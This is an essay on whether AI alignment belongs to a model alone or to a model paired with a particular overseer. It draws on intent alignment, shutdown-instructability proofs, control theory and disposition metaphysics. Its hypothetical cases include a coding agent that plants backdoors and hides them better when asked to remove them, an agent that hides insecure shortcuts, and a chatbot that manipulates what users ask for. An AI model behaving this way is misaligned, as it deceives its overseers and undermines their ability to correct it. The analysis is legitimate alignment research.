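# Is alignment a property of an AI model or of a human-AI pairing?

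## What does it mean to call an AI aligned, and with whom?

AI alignment is the branch of research that tries to make AI systems do what people want, or act according to human values. In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) trace the phrase to around 2016, when researchers used it for the problem of keeping highly capable future systems from acting against human interests. Academics and companies then adopted it and now apply it to everyday chatbots and coding tools.

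People usually use "aligned" to describe a model on its own. For example, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that Mythos 5 had shown little misaligned behaviour in automated tests, and that Fable 5's level of alignment would be similar because the two are the same underlying model. That inference holds if alignment is a property of the model itself. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe and colleagues (2026) explain this usage by noting that engineers apply alignment training to a model, so they test the model and then call it aligned.

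Some writers think alignment is a relational property, which a system has only in relation to something else, as a key fits one lock and not another. One version of this view is the overseer-relative account, on which a system is aligned only relative to a person who understands it well enough to anticipate, check and correct it. The same model could then be aligned for an expert but not for a novice.

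### One-place and two-place words

"Tall" needs one name to make a sentence, as in "Maria is tall," while "taller than" needs two, as in "Maria is taller than Tom." Logicians call "tall" a one-place word and "taller than" a two-place word. People get confused when a word seems to have one place but really has two. Even "tall" may be such a word, since a tall six-year-old is shorter than nearly every adult.

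In *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues that attractiveness depends on both the admirer and the one admired. His example is old pulp magazine covers that showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women. The illustrator treated the woman's attractiveness as a fact about her that any creature would notice, without realizing that he was using himself as the admirer. Similarly, whether a building is on the left or right side of the road depends on the direction of travel.

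Yudkowsky does not conclude that the one-place use is always wrong. Programmers have an operation called currying, in which they fix one input of a function and get back a function with one input fewer. Addition takes two numbers. Fix one of them at 2, and what remains is "add two", which takes a single number. In the same way:

- Left(direction, building) has two places.
- Left_north(building) has one place, because the direction is now part of the function.

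Whether a building is on the left depends on which way you are driving, but even southbound drivers can agree that it is on the left for someone driving north. Similarly, it is fine to call a model simply "aligned" as long as the speaker can say with what. Anthropic's announcement counted cooperating with a user's misuse of the model among the misaligned actions. This suggests that the model in that test was not supposed to be aligned with the user, at least when the user was trying to misuse it.

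### Trying and succeeding

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defined alignment as a relation between an AI and its operator. An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when A is trying to do what H wants it to do. This sense of the word is called intent alignment.

A great deal hangs on "trying". Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who is doing their best for H. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction, miss a bad side effect or be wrong about what H would mind, and still be aligned. Suppose the assistant believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, when in fact H prefers oranges. The assistant is trying to do what H wants, and is wrong about what that is. Christiano calls this aligned. (Philosophers would say that he intends the definition *de dicto*. On the *de re* reading, the assistant would have to be after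 the thing H actually wants, the oranges.)

So knowledge and skill are separate from alignment on this definition. An assistant who learned everything about H would make fewer mistakes and be a better assistant, but would be no more aligned than before. Christiano does allow that if the assistant cannot recognise H or communicate with H at all, it may not mean much to ask whether the two are aligned.

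Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise. It is unclear how to apply words like "intention" or "motive" to an AI system, and a system's motives cannot simply be inferred from the objective that training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but it would be wrong to infer that humans are trying to have as many children as possible. He thinks "what H wants" is even more problematic. He also grants that a broader definition would be defensible, but he likes it less because it includes many subproblems that he considers less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. That reason concerns how to divide up research, so someone with a different purpose, such as deciding who should be using a system unsupervised, could reasonably define alignment differently.

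The definition considers only what H wants from A. It doesn't depend on what H knows about A, including whether H could have predicted that A would bring home apples, or on whether H would check the bag or could send A back to the shop.

### Relative to what?

People who say that alignment is relative can mean at least three things by it, and they often run them together.

They may mean that alignment is relative to a target, the person or group whose wishes or values the system should serve, such as Christiano's H. In *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar start from the premise that alignment is a relation and not a property of a single system, and show how much depends on how one describes the human side. One of their cases is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that produced fantasies about hacking in a conversation with a New York Times reporter, declared love for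 him and urged him to leave his marriage. Most people took this for plain misalignment, and the reporter presumably did want to stay with his wife. But he had also come for a shocking story, which Sydney gave him. Microsoft probably wanted a product that offends nobody, though some part of the company probably wanted the attention. Kulveit and Hadshar argue that Sydney did pretty well by some of these wishes, and that even one person or company contains several possible targets. Anyone who calls a system "aligned" or "misaligned" therefore has to pick one.

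Company documents also leave open whose intent an AI should be aligned with. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, lists "faithfulness to human intent" among the five values that should guide its models. But the intentions of the user, the business whose app she is using, and OpenAI can conflict.

Another view is that alignment is relative to a deployment, meaning the tools a system can reach, the workflow it sits in and the institution around it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued something similar about safety in an essay that the Berkman Klein Center (2024) publicised. They said that safety is not a property of models, and that a model, like a computer, cannot be made impossible to misuse. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes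 on the system or the setting around it. That seems right, but it does not settle whether alignment is a property of the model alone, because changing one thing can change how it relates to another, as when a locksmith files a key to fit a lock.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model that the company releases in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. It is reasonable to expect much the same behaviour from both for a tendency like deception, but not for anything that depends on the safeguards or on who is using the model.

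The third claim, that alignment is relative to an overseer, is the one that bears on whether alignment belongs to a model or to a human-AI pairing. An overseer is the person who directs an AI, checks its work and can correct it. That may be a user, an operator who sets the system up for other people, or a training evaluator who rates a model's answers during training. A pairing is one particular AI system with one overseer. Often the overseer is also the target, which is probably why people confuse the two. But a training evaluator is an overseer without being the target, because she judges the answers but nobody is building the model to serve her private wishes.

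Overseers differ in their mental models. A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. It doesn't require knowledge of the system's insides. Dog owners, for example, can predict what their dog will do when the doorbell rings without knowing any neurology. Predictability is how accurately a given person can say in advance what a system will do or where it will fail. It varies from person to person, so the statement "this model is predictable" is also incomplete unless we specify who is making the predictions.

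### One coding agent, two people

Suppose two people use the same AI coding agent, a system that writes, runs and edits software from plain English instructions. One is a senior engineer who has worked with the agent for months, and the other has never programmed. Both want a website that lets a small music school's customers book lessons and keeps their details private.

Suppose the agent is intent-aligned with both of them, meaning it is trying to build what each of them wants. Suppose also that when a request leaves something open, the agent picks an option and carries on without asking. This is compatible with Christiano's definition, since he expects an aligned AI to weigh whether a question is worth the interruption and sometimes get that wrong.

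The engineer knows about the habit, so she checks who the agent has allowed to read the customer records and changes that if it was a bad decision. The beginner sees a website that works and doesn't know there was a decision to make.

The engineer and the beginner want the same thing, and the agent tries equally hard for both, so the two cases don't differ in whose wishes it serves. On the overseer-relative account, the agent is aligned for the engineer but not for the beginner. On Christiano's definition, it is equally aligned with both, and the beginner is just less able to catch its mistakes.

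The two share a target to the extent that both would say they want customers' details kept private, and the beginner would presumably make the same choice as she does about access to the customer records if someone explained it to him. They differ in whether they can anticipate what the agent will do. One could object that they don't want the same program, because he has never thought about where a website keeps those records and so has no opinion about access to them. Perhaps his wishes are less detailed than hers, and the target therefore differs too. This objection has some force, and real cases will often be unclear in this way.

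The target can also vary while the overseers are held fixed. Suppose two engineers know the agent equally well, but one wants the booking site to track its visitors and the other wants no tracking. An agent that insists on leaving tracking out serves only the second engineer, even though both predicted what it would do. The deployment can also vary while the engineer and the request stay the same. One company might let the agent only propose changes for a colleague to approve, while another lets it publish directly to the live site.

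The engineer has two advantages over the beginner that the word "expert" does not distinguish. Her domain expertise, or knowledge of the subject of the task, lets her recognise badly protected customer records when she sees them. Her AI familiarity, or knowledge of how this particular AI behaves, helps her know where to look. An equally senior colleague who opens the agent for the first time has only the domain expertise, while a hobbyist who has used it every day for a year but still cannot read code has only the AI familiarity. It is not obvious which of them would be the better overseer.

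### No standard meaning to appeal to

It would be convenient if the field had a settled definition that ruled the overseer in or out. It does not. Jha and colleagues begin from the observation that alignment is a binary relation, and ask of each research tradition what it is trying to align, and to what. They find three main answers:

- *Task reliability.* A system is aligned if it does what its developers or users want, and any shortfall in competence counts as misalignment. They cite the paper on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, whose authors described language models as not aligned with their users because the outputs could be untruthful, toxic or simply unhelpful. Christiano's assistant with the apples would fail by this standard.
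- *Social judiciousness.* A deployed system is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society. A recommender system that maximises clicks, exactly as its designers wished, can still be misaligned because it feeds addiction or polarisation.
- *Takeover avoidance.* A system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. Researchers in this tradition worry above all about advanced systems that hide their objectives until humans can no longer interfere.

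Jha and colleagues argue that these ideals can conflict. For example, training a model to make up fewer facts helps with social judiciousness, but someone worried about takeover may object that it makes the model more competent. None of the three definitions includes how well the person in charge understands the system, which matters for the overseer-relative account.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026), a philosopher at Durham University, wants to replace the question of whether a system is aligned with the question of whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". The framework comes from economics, where a principal (say, an employer) delegates work to an agent (an employee) whose interests may differ and whose work the principal cannot fully observe. LaCroix argues that an AI system can be misaligned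 along three axes, two of which are objectives and principals. The objectives axis concerns whether the system's formal goal captures what the principal wants. The principals axis concerns whose goals count, and is a version of target-relativity, in which a model can be well aligned relative to one principal and misaligned relative to another.

The information axis is the one that resembles overseer-relativity. Problems arise here because the principal lacks the knowledge "to assess, verify, or predict the agent's behaviour". The principal may misjudge the agent's abilities before delegating, be unable to see what it is doing, or be unable to verify the result. LaCroix holds that any of these can produce misalignment even if the system's objective is perfect. Economists already accept that a human agent with exactly the principal's incentives can still do something the principal does not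 want, because the two have different information.

LaCroix attributes the shortage of information mostly to the systems, which are large, opaque and hard to interpret, and says much less about how two principals might differ in their understanding of the same system. But the framework allows for such differences. If the beginner replaces the engineer, the agent's objective and the wishes it serves stay the same, but the information gap widens. Under LaCroix's definition, the wider gap leaves more room for misalignment, while under Christiano's it doesn't affect alignment, even though it may make a large difference to the music school's customers.

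## Why might alignment depend on a person who can model the AI?

One can put the case for the overseer-relative account in four lines:

1. An AI system serves a person's purposes only if that person can direct and correct it.
2. Directing and correcting a system require anticipating what it will do.
3. People differ in how well they can anticipate what a given system will do.
4. So the same system can be aligned for one person and not for another.

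In the music school example, the engineer knows that the coding agent settles open questions without asking. This helps her correct the agent and also lets her tell it in advance who may read the customer records.

"Serves" has to mean something like "serves reliably" here, because the agent may happen to protect the records properly, and then the beginner gets what he wanted without correcting anything. A defender of the argument would reply that he was lucky and that his next website might not turn out as well.

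The argument also gives only a necessary condition for alignment. Suppose an agent always plants a backdoor in the same file of the software it writes, and the engineer deletes it every time. She can predict this agent perfectly and correct it, but hardly anyone would call it aligned for her. So on a sensible version of the account, alignment requires the overseer's understanding but also depends on what the system is trying to do.

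### A weak version and a strong version

The first three lines are about whether a system serves someone's purposes, while the fourth is about whether it is aligned. People can fill the gap between the two in different ways.

The weak version of the account is that a person's ability to model an AI affects how well things go for that person. Christiano could accept this without changing his definition of alignment.

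On the strong version, the ability to model the AI is part of what alignment is, so it would be false to call the agent aligned with the beginner, however hard it tried. This needs an extra premise, that a system is aligned with a person only if it reliably serves that person's purposes. Christiano's definition is incompatible with that premise, since his assistant with the apples is aligned and still brings home the wrong fruit. (Another objection is that the strong version confuses being aligned with being known to be aligned.)

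Even the weak version can matter a lot. Suppose the engineer and the beginner can each choose between two coding agents, A and B. In this invented example, A fails on 100 of 1,000 tasks and B fails on 150. A's failures are scattered, and most of them look like working software until something goes wrong. B's failures nearly all follow the simple pattern of getting dates and times wrong. Anyone can check for that by booking a test lesson and seeing where it appears in the calendar.

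| Per 1,000 tasks (invented figures) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 150 |
| Failures the engineer catches | 80 | 126 |
| Failures the engineer misses | 20 | 24 |
| Failures the beginner catches | 20 | 120 |
| Failures the beginner misses | 80 | 30 |

The engineer does slightly better with A, and the beginner does much better with B. Someone who only counted failures would recommend A to both, and the beginner would have 50 more uncaught failures than with B.

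B fails one and a half times as often as A, so a person is better off with B only if their miss rate for B's failures is less than two-thirds of their miss rate for A's. The engineer misses 20% of A's failures and 16% of B's, a ratio of four-fifths, and is therefore better off with A. The beginner is better off with B, because they miss 80% of A's failures and only 20% of B's. Statisticians would call this an interaction effect, because it depends on the particular pairing of agent and user, beyond what either contributes on average.

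Comparing these numbers assumes that every uncaught failure is equally bad. But 20 leaks of customers' details could easily be worse than 24 lessons at the wrong hour, and then the engineer should choose B as well. It also assumes that a caught failure is harmless. The beginner has 120 of B's failures to deal with, and noticing that a lesson is at the wrong time doesn't help him much if he can't get the agent to fix it.

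We can describe all of this without the word "aligned" by saying that B is safer or more useful for the beginner. So the example supports the weak version but doesn't show whether the strong version is true.

### Can people correct what they cannot predict?

The premise that correcting a system requires anticipating it has a well-known precursor in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator, such as an airport's control tower, that is meant to keep outcomes steady despite disturbances like snow. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when the outcomes vary little. They proved that the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to a given state of the system in the same way.

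For the proof, suppose that a best possible regulator sometimes responded to the same state with two different actions, and that these led to different outcomes. It could then shift towards whichever outcome was already more common. This would make the outcomes less varied, lowering their entropy, so the regulator was not the best possible after all. All the actions such a regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and one can drop all but one of them without any loss. This leaves a function from the system's states to the regulator's actions. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system, and they conclude that anyone who wants to control something well has to build a model of it.

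That is weaker than the title suggests, because a function from states to actions can be a plain list of rules, such as "if the agent touches the customer records, stop it". Someone could follow that rule with no idea why the agent behaves as it does or what it will do next. Conant and Ashby also admit that a needlessly complicated regulator can be just as successful without being a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem does not establish the claim in its title. They prove instead that whenever a regulator can keep a system within acceptable bounds, an observer can interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them on what it senses. But those beliefs may be trivial, and it is the observer who attributes them to the regulator. Neither theorem shows that an overseer needs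 a rich mental model of an AI to control it.

Conant and Ashby also make a more useful distinction here, between reacting to an error and acting before it happens. A cow whose blood has cooled produces more heat in its muscles and liver, but it can also respond to cold air on its skin before its blood cools. They call waiting for an error "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation", because some error always has to happen before the correction starts.

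Correcting errors after they appear is the inferior method, but it works up to a point and requires no predictions. The beginner can open the website, see that the lessons are an hour late and tell the agent to fix them. He gets into trouble when he doesn't notice an error, or notices it too late, for example after strangers have been able to read his customers' details for months. So the premise seems right about failures that are hidden, harmful or hard to undo, but not about minor, obvious ones, such as a bad first draft of an email, which the user can just ask the AI to rewrite.

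Researchers who study human oversight support the premise in roughly this limited form. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for high-risk uses such as reading head scans. It states that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have enough control to take it. How well they catch errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of identifying them, and how well the available interventions work. In the invented example, the beginner catches so many of B's errors because they are easy to detect, not because the beginner is any more capable.

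Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that a person is effective at overseeing a system if and only if that person meets four conditions:

- *Causal power.* They can change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives them none.
- *Epistemic access.* They know enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve.
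- *Self-control.* They can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone whose mind wanders after hours of watching a fleet of driverless cars may lack this.
- *Fitting intentions.* They want to reduce the risk.

A mental model of the AI falls under epistemic access, and Sterz and colleagues say a person's knowledge need not be perfect. Epistemic access is only one of the four conditions. An engineer who understood the coding agent completely would still lack causal power if her employer gave her no authority to stop it. Both groups of researchers ask when oversight reduces risk. They do not infer that a system is misaligned when its overseer is ineffective, so their work supports the weak version but not the strong one.

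### Can an AI serve someone who cannot correct it?

The argument depends mostly on the premise that an AI serves only those who can direct and correct it. If an AI can serve someone well without any correction, then it doesn't matter for alignment what correction requires or who is good at it. The premise is far from obvious, because good surgeons serve their patients even though most patients can't correct them.

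The most exact treatment of the question comes from Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*. In their set-up, an AI acts, a person decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the AI then decides how to respond. The result has some value, U, for the person, with zero as the neutral level. Carey and Everitt call an AI's way of behaving "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience.* If the person requests shutdown, the AI shuts down with probability 1.
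- *Vigilance.* The AI behaves in such a way that the person is certain to request shutdown whenever it is needed. It is needed when E[U | what the person observes] is lower than E[U if the AI shuts down | what the person observes], where E stands for the expected (average) value.
- *Caution.* Shutting down does no harm on average, so E[U if the AI shuts down] ≥ 0. This rules out an AI that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable.

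They prove that any AI meeting these conditions is beneficial, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. If carrying on looks worse than shutting down, given what the person can observe when deciding, a vigilant person requests shutdown and an obedient AI complies. If carrying on looks no worse on that same evidence, the person does at least as well as under shutdown, whether or not they request it. So on average the person does at least as well as if the AI had always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero.

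The proof fails without a vigilant person, so the guarantee depends on the human as well as the AI. Carey and Everitt call shutdown instructability "explicitly a joint property of the agent and human". An AI has it only relative to a particular person and interaction. This is very close to the strong version of the overseer-relative account, but differs in important ways.

A person can be vigilant without being able to predict anything. Carey and Everitt's definition of vigilance permits more shutdown requests than necessary, so the beginner could satisfy it by throwing away every website the agent builds. They point out that knowing more about what the AI will do helps a person to be vigilant with fewer requests. On their definitions, then, the benefit of the engineer's understanding is that she can keep more of the agent's work and still be safe.

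Vigilance also depends on what the person can observe. Suppose the agent's websites are worth having on the whole, but a few expose customers' details and the beginner can't tell which. He counts as vigilant if he keeps his website, even if it later turns out to be one of the bad ones. The theorem guarantees him a good result on average, but he may still miss the failure.

The biggest difference is that Carey and Everitt reserve the word "alignment" for AIs that shut down whenever that would be better for the person, given what the person observes, whether or not the person asks. They call such an AI "shutdown aligned" and prove that it is beneficial if it is also cautious. This is a counterexample to the premise, because such an AI can serve someone who never corrects it.

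Their example is a chatbot that manipulates what the user asks for and then does the opposite, but in a way that means it still shuts down whenever it should. The user benefits but has no control. If the user's wishes change and they now simply want the chatbot to obey, its expected value falls to −1, and the user would have been better off shutting it down, for a value of 0.

Carey and Everitt therefore ask whether an AI would still do at least as well as shutting down if the person had different wishes and made correspondingly different requests. They prove that an AI passes this test, for every such change that leaves the person vigilant, if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. So an AI that knows what someone wants can serve that person without correction as long as those wishes stay the same. The premise is much more plausible for people who might change their minds or whose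 wishes the AI might have misread, which includes nearly everyone.

### Other views of alignment as a relation

Several other writers think that alignment involves a person as well as an AI, but they are mostly not thinking of the person's ability to predict the AI. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, are interested in people who use an AI for a particular job, such as writing an app that keeps a to-do list. They describe three things that the user and the AI need to align on:

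- *Specification alignment* concerns what the AI should do. Before starting, a coding assistant might describe the app it is about to write, so that the user can amend the description.
- *Process alignment* concerns how the AI should do it. The assistant might say which existing code libraries it will use, and let the user choose others.
- *Evaluation alignment* concerns whether the user can verify and understand the result. The assistant might add comments to the code or run the app in a safe test environment.

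Specification and process alignment correspond to directing an AI, and a user needs evaluation alignment to correct it. Terry and colleagues note that a novice developer may need more help than an expert to understand the code, and that with sufficiently advanced AI it may be impossible to let users fully check the output "for many user-task combinations". In their terms, we could say that the coding agent has better evaluation alignment with the engineer than with the beginner.

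Terry and colleagues don't say, however, that a model is misaligned because its user is a novice. Their three kinds of alignment are goals for people who design AI products, and they leave aside safety and deceptive AI. If the beginner can't check the agent's work, someone who holds the overseer-relative account might look for a better overseer, whereas Terry and colleagues would have the agent explain in plain English which decisions it made about the customer records. Sometimes the user has to adjust, as when an assistant warns that it never learned a certain programming language. Researchers call adjustment by both the AI and the user bidirectional alignment.

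LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that robust value alignment is impossible without linguistic communication. The argument uses the same economics of delegation as LaCroix's 2026 framework, but attributes the problem to unequal information rather than conflicting values. Suppose one player picks a number and another has to guess it, and both win a prize if the guess is right. The players want the same thing, but they will still usually lose unless they can communicate. LaCroix thinks only language is precise and flexible enough to convey complicated wishes. Asking people what they want is also quicker than having an AI infer it from their behaviour, which many different goals could explain.

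LaCroix also argues the converse, that conflicting values alone cause no problem. In a standard economic model, an employer who knew everything the employee knew could write a contract that made even a selfish employee behave as the employer wished. LaCroix acknowledges that this is an idealisation. It looks especially doubtful for AI, because contracts work through rewards and penalties, and it is not clear that an AI system would care about these or that anyone could enforce them.

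The engineer and the beginner both write to the agent in English, so the ability to communicate doesn't explain why the engineer does better. She does better because she knows what to say, for example that only teachers may see the customer records. Communication and prediction can help each other, but they are different relations, since a person can predict a system that has no language, such as a thermostat. LaCroix claims only that language is necessary for alignment, and doubted in 2024 that language models really had it, arguing that they learn the form of words and not their meaning. But LaCroix also allows that a merely functional grasp of language might be enough to fix some kinds of misalignment, and a coding agent that builds a website from English instructions has at least that.

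*Align to flourish*, the mission statement of Softmax, a company co-founded by Emmett Shear, disagrees most sharply with the overseer-relative account. It describes "organic alignment", which arises when individuals depend on one another and come to share the goal of the whole group's flourishing. Softmax bases the idea on how muscle cells and liver cells do different jobs but keep the same body alive. It describes organic alignment as a constant process of learning, and *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* similarly treats alignment in use as something that people and AI systems maintain by interacting.

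Organic alignment, like the overseer-relative account, makes alignment a relation, but it has no overseer. In the a16z podcast conversation *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (2025), Shear argues that controlling and steering AI is a fatally flawed approach, and that people should instead build AI that cares about them and can refuse harmful requests. Softmax's reason is that control works only until the person in charge is wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter.

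This is a good objection to the view that more correction is always better. An engineer who can predict and correct her agent can also talk it out of a correct decision, and Gaube and colleagues likewise warn that human overseers can introduce errors of their own. But organic alignment is still at an early stage as an alternative. Softmax is running simulations in which simple agents learn to cooperate in game-like worlds, and plans to work up from there to alignment with humans. Softmax says most AI labs still rely on control, so for now the beginner's customers depend on someone being able to notice and correct the agent's mistakes.

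## Is being aligned different from being known to be aligned?

An obvious objection to the overseer-relative account is that it mistakes evidence of alignment for alignment itself. A wild mushroom can be safe to eat even if nobody in the village knows it is. The villagers would be sensible to avoid it and a mushroom expert would be sensible to eat it, but the mushroom is equally safe for all of them. Likewise, the engineer may be better able than the beginner to tell whether the coding agent is aligned, and to cope if it isn't, but that doesn't make the agent any more aligned for her.

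If alignment were the same thing as predictability, an AI saboteur whose every move its overseer could predict would be aligned, and an AI benefactor that nobody could predict would not be.

### The predictable saboteur

The agent that plants a backdoor in the same file every time is a saboteur of this kind. A well-meaning but buggy agent might copy an old template into that file without noticing that the template contains the same backdoor. The engineer can predict both agents perfectly and fixes both with the same deletion, so the music school gets equally safe websites from either. But if she asks for help in removing the backdoor permanently, the buggy agent will help her and the saboteur will look for a better place to hide it. She may well predict that too, but she would be predicting that the agent will work against her.

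Predictability isn't sufficient for alignment, so a sensible version of the account also requires the right aims. But requiring the right aims already rules out the saboteur, so the requirement that people understand the system may be unnecessary. That depends on whether a system that nobody understands could be aligned.

### The opaque benefactor

Suppose a system always does what its user would want if they thought it over, but nobody, including its developers, can predict what it will do. The system is aligned by Christiano's definition, but on the strong version of the overseer-relative account it isn't aligned with anyone.

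AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is only a partial counterexample to the overseer-relative account. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that AlphaGo's designers did not foresee its every move but still, at some higher level, intended its good play. They could presumably predict that it would beat most opponents without being able to say how, and a defender of the account could say that this was enough. In a clear counterexample, people could predict neither the benefactor's methods nor that things would turn out well.

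A benefactor can't easily stay that opaque, because people keep track of its successes and failures. If a system fails on a proportion p of tasks, independently each time, the chance that it completes 1,000 tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^1000, which is below 5% if p is more than about 0.3%. So after 1,000 successes, its users can be fairly confident that it fails less often than that, though they still have no idea how it works. But the calculation assumes that the next tasks will be like the last ones, so it can't rule out a saboteur that completes every task correctly until it finds a target worth the trouble.

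A defender of the relational view would naturally reply that nobody can safely rely on an opaque benefactor or correct it. But "safely" can mean either that no harm will follow or that people have good reason to believe none will. Relying on the benefactor is safe only in the first sense. Similarly, a lorry driver should avoid a bridge that nobody has inspected, even if it is sound. Correction matters only if something needs correcting, and in this example nothing does. Even if users change their minds, a real benefactor would adjust to what they now want.

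The reply works better where people have to act alongside the system. A driverless car that brakes and turns without any pattern other drivers can make out will cause accidents, however clever each manoeuvre is, because nobody can fit their own driving around it. To do people good on the road, a system would therefore have to make itself predictable, as a good driver does by indicating before turning. Where people only receive the result, as with the design of a new drug, a system could do them good without their foreseeing anything it does.

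So a system doesn't generally have to be predictable to try to help, or to succeed, but it often has to be predictable for people to be justified in relying on it. The strong version of the account is right only if "aligned" means something like "fit for this person to rely on", which is a reasonable use of the word.

### Glasses and keys

Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar question concerning dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A common example is fragility. A glass on a shelf is fragile if it tends to break when hit, even if nothing ever hits it. Alignment looks like a disposition too, since someone who calls a coding agent aligned usually means that it would behave well on tasks it hasn't yet been given.

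A property is intrinsic if a thing has it purely because of how that thing is, and extrinsic if it depends on the surroundings. An astronaut on the Moon keeps all her mass but loses most of her weight, so mass is intrinsic and weight is extrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) quotes a test from the philosopher David Lewis: perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties, while duplicates in different surroundings differ in their extrinsic ones. (Extrinsic is not quite the same as relational. Having legs longer than your arms involves a relation, but only between parts of you. The relation in the overseer-relative account is to somebody outside the system.)

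AI companies run exact copies of one model for millions of people. Suppose the engineer and the beginner have one copy each. On the strong version of the account, hers is aligned and his isn't, which makes alignment extrinsic. If she retired and gave him her copy, it would stop being aligned without changing at all. Philosophers call this a "mere Cambridge" change. Their stock example is Xanthippe, who became a widow when her husband Socrates died, although the real change happened to him. This consequence sounds odd for alignment, but it doesn't refute the account, since Xanthippe really did become a widow.

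Fragility seems to be intrinsic. A glass in a well-packed box won't break when someone drops the box, but many philosophers think it is still fragile, because the packing prevents the breakage without altering the glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the packing a "masker". The engineer who deletes the backdoors is a masker too. Her websites are safe, but the agent still tends to sabotage them, and the sabotage would show if she stopped deleting the backdoors. The same entry describes a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but would break if struck, because someone who hates styrofoam would hear the noise and tear it up. The dish would break because of the person rather than its own fragility, just as a website may be safe because of the engineer rather than the agent.

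The philosophers Choi and Gundersen hold instead that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Someone could similarly say that while the engineer is on duty, the saboteur isn't disposed to harm the school. The disagreement is mostly about which conditions to include when describing the disposition, since everyone expects the glass to break if it is struck outside the box.

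The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker observed, however, that his key could lose its disposition to open his front door if someone replaced the lock, even though the key itself hadn't changed. One reply is that the key was only ever disposed to open locks of a certain type, and it still is. We could similarly say that both copies of the coding agent, whoever owns them, are disposed to build safe websites for anyone who says clearly who may read the customer records. This is currying again, because the description of the property now includes what the overseer knows to say.

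In *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003), Jennifer McKitrick argues that this reply fails and that many dispositions are extrinsic. Her examples include weight, vulnerability, visibility and recognisability. Seungbae Park disputes both her definition and her examples, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry agrees with her that not all dispositions are intrinsic.

Recognisability is the closest of these to what the overseer-relative account describes. A film star who is recognised at home may go unnoticed in a country where nobody has seen her films, although her face is the same. Predictability similarly depends on what the people around the system have learned about it. What the system is trying to do, once we have settled whose wishes count, is more like fragility, because it stays the same wherever a copy of the system is used. People who locate alignment in the model seem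 to have these aims in mind, while defenders of the overseer-relative account are thinking about the fit between the system and a person, so much of the dispute is about which of the two should be called alignment.

### Full and practical alignment

Even aims may show themselves only in some surroundings. Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that the designers did not intend and that arises from problems with the system's objectives. As on Christiano's definition, an honest mistake doesn't count. Carlsmith then distinguishes two standards:

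- *Full alignment.* The system would not engage in misaligned behaviour on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of our universe.
- *Practical alignment.* The system does not engage in misaligned behaviour on any of the inputs it will in fact receive.

"Inputs" means information that arrives through the channels the designers intended. A model can be fully aligned even if rewriting its internals would make it misaligned, just as a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery would change that.

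Carlsmith notes that practical alignment holds relative to a set of inputs. One of his examples is an AI that should supply electricity to two towns but, because of a fault in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. If we installed an exact copy in a region that never has such storms, the copy would be practically aligned there, though neither the original nor the copy would be fully aligned.

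The user of a chatbot or a coding agent determines many of the conditions it operates in. Suppose, unlike in the original example, that the coding agent has a real fault in its objectives: whenever a request doesn't mention security, it takes the quickest route and conceals this. The engineer knows about the fault and mentions security every time. The agent is then practically aligned when she uses it but not when the beginner does, and the difference comes from what she knows. This is probably the best support for the strong version, because Carlsmith's definition is of alignment, not just usefulness or safety.

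But practical alignment depends on the inputs a model receives, not on how well the user understands it. If the engineer sends the beginner her standard instructions and he pastes them in, he gets the same behaviour from the agent as she does, though he understands it no better than before. Greater understanding can also make a model less aligned in practice. A professional tester who knows a model's weak points will give it inputs that no ordinary customer would think of, so the same model could be practically aligned for the customer but not for the tester.

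Carlsmith says that we ultimately care about practical alignment. He still thinks full alignment is very desirable, because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting or controlling what a system will encounter. The engineer's arrangement requires such prediction or control, so it fails the first time she forgets to mention security.

### Conduct that looks wrong whoever is watching

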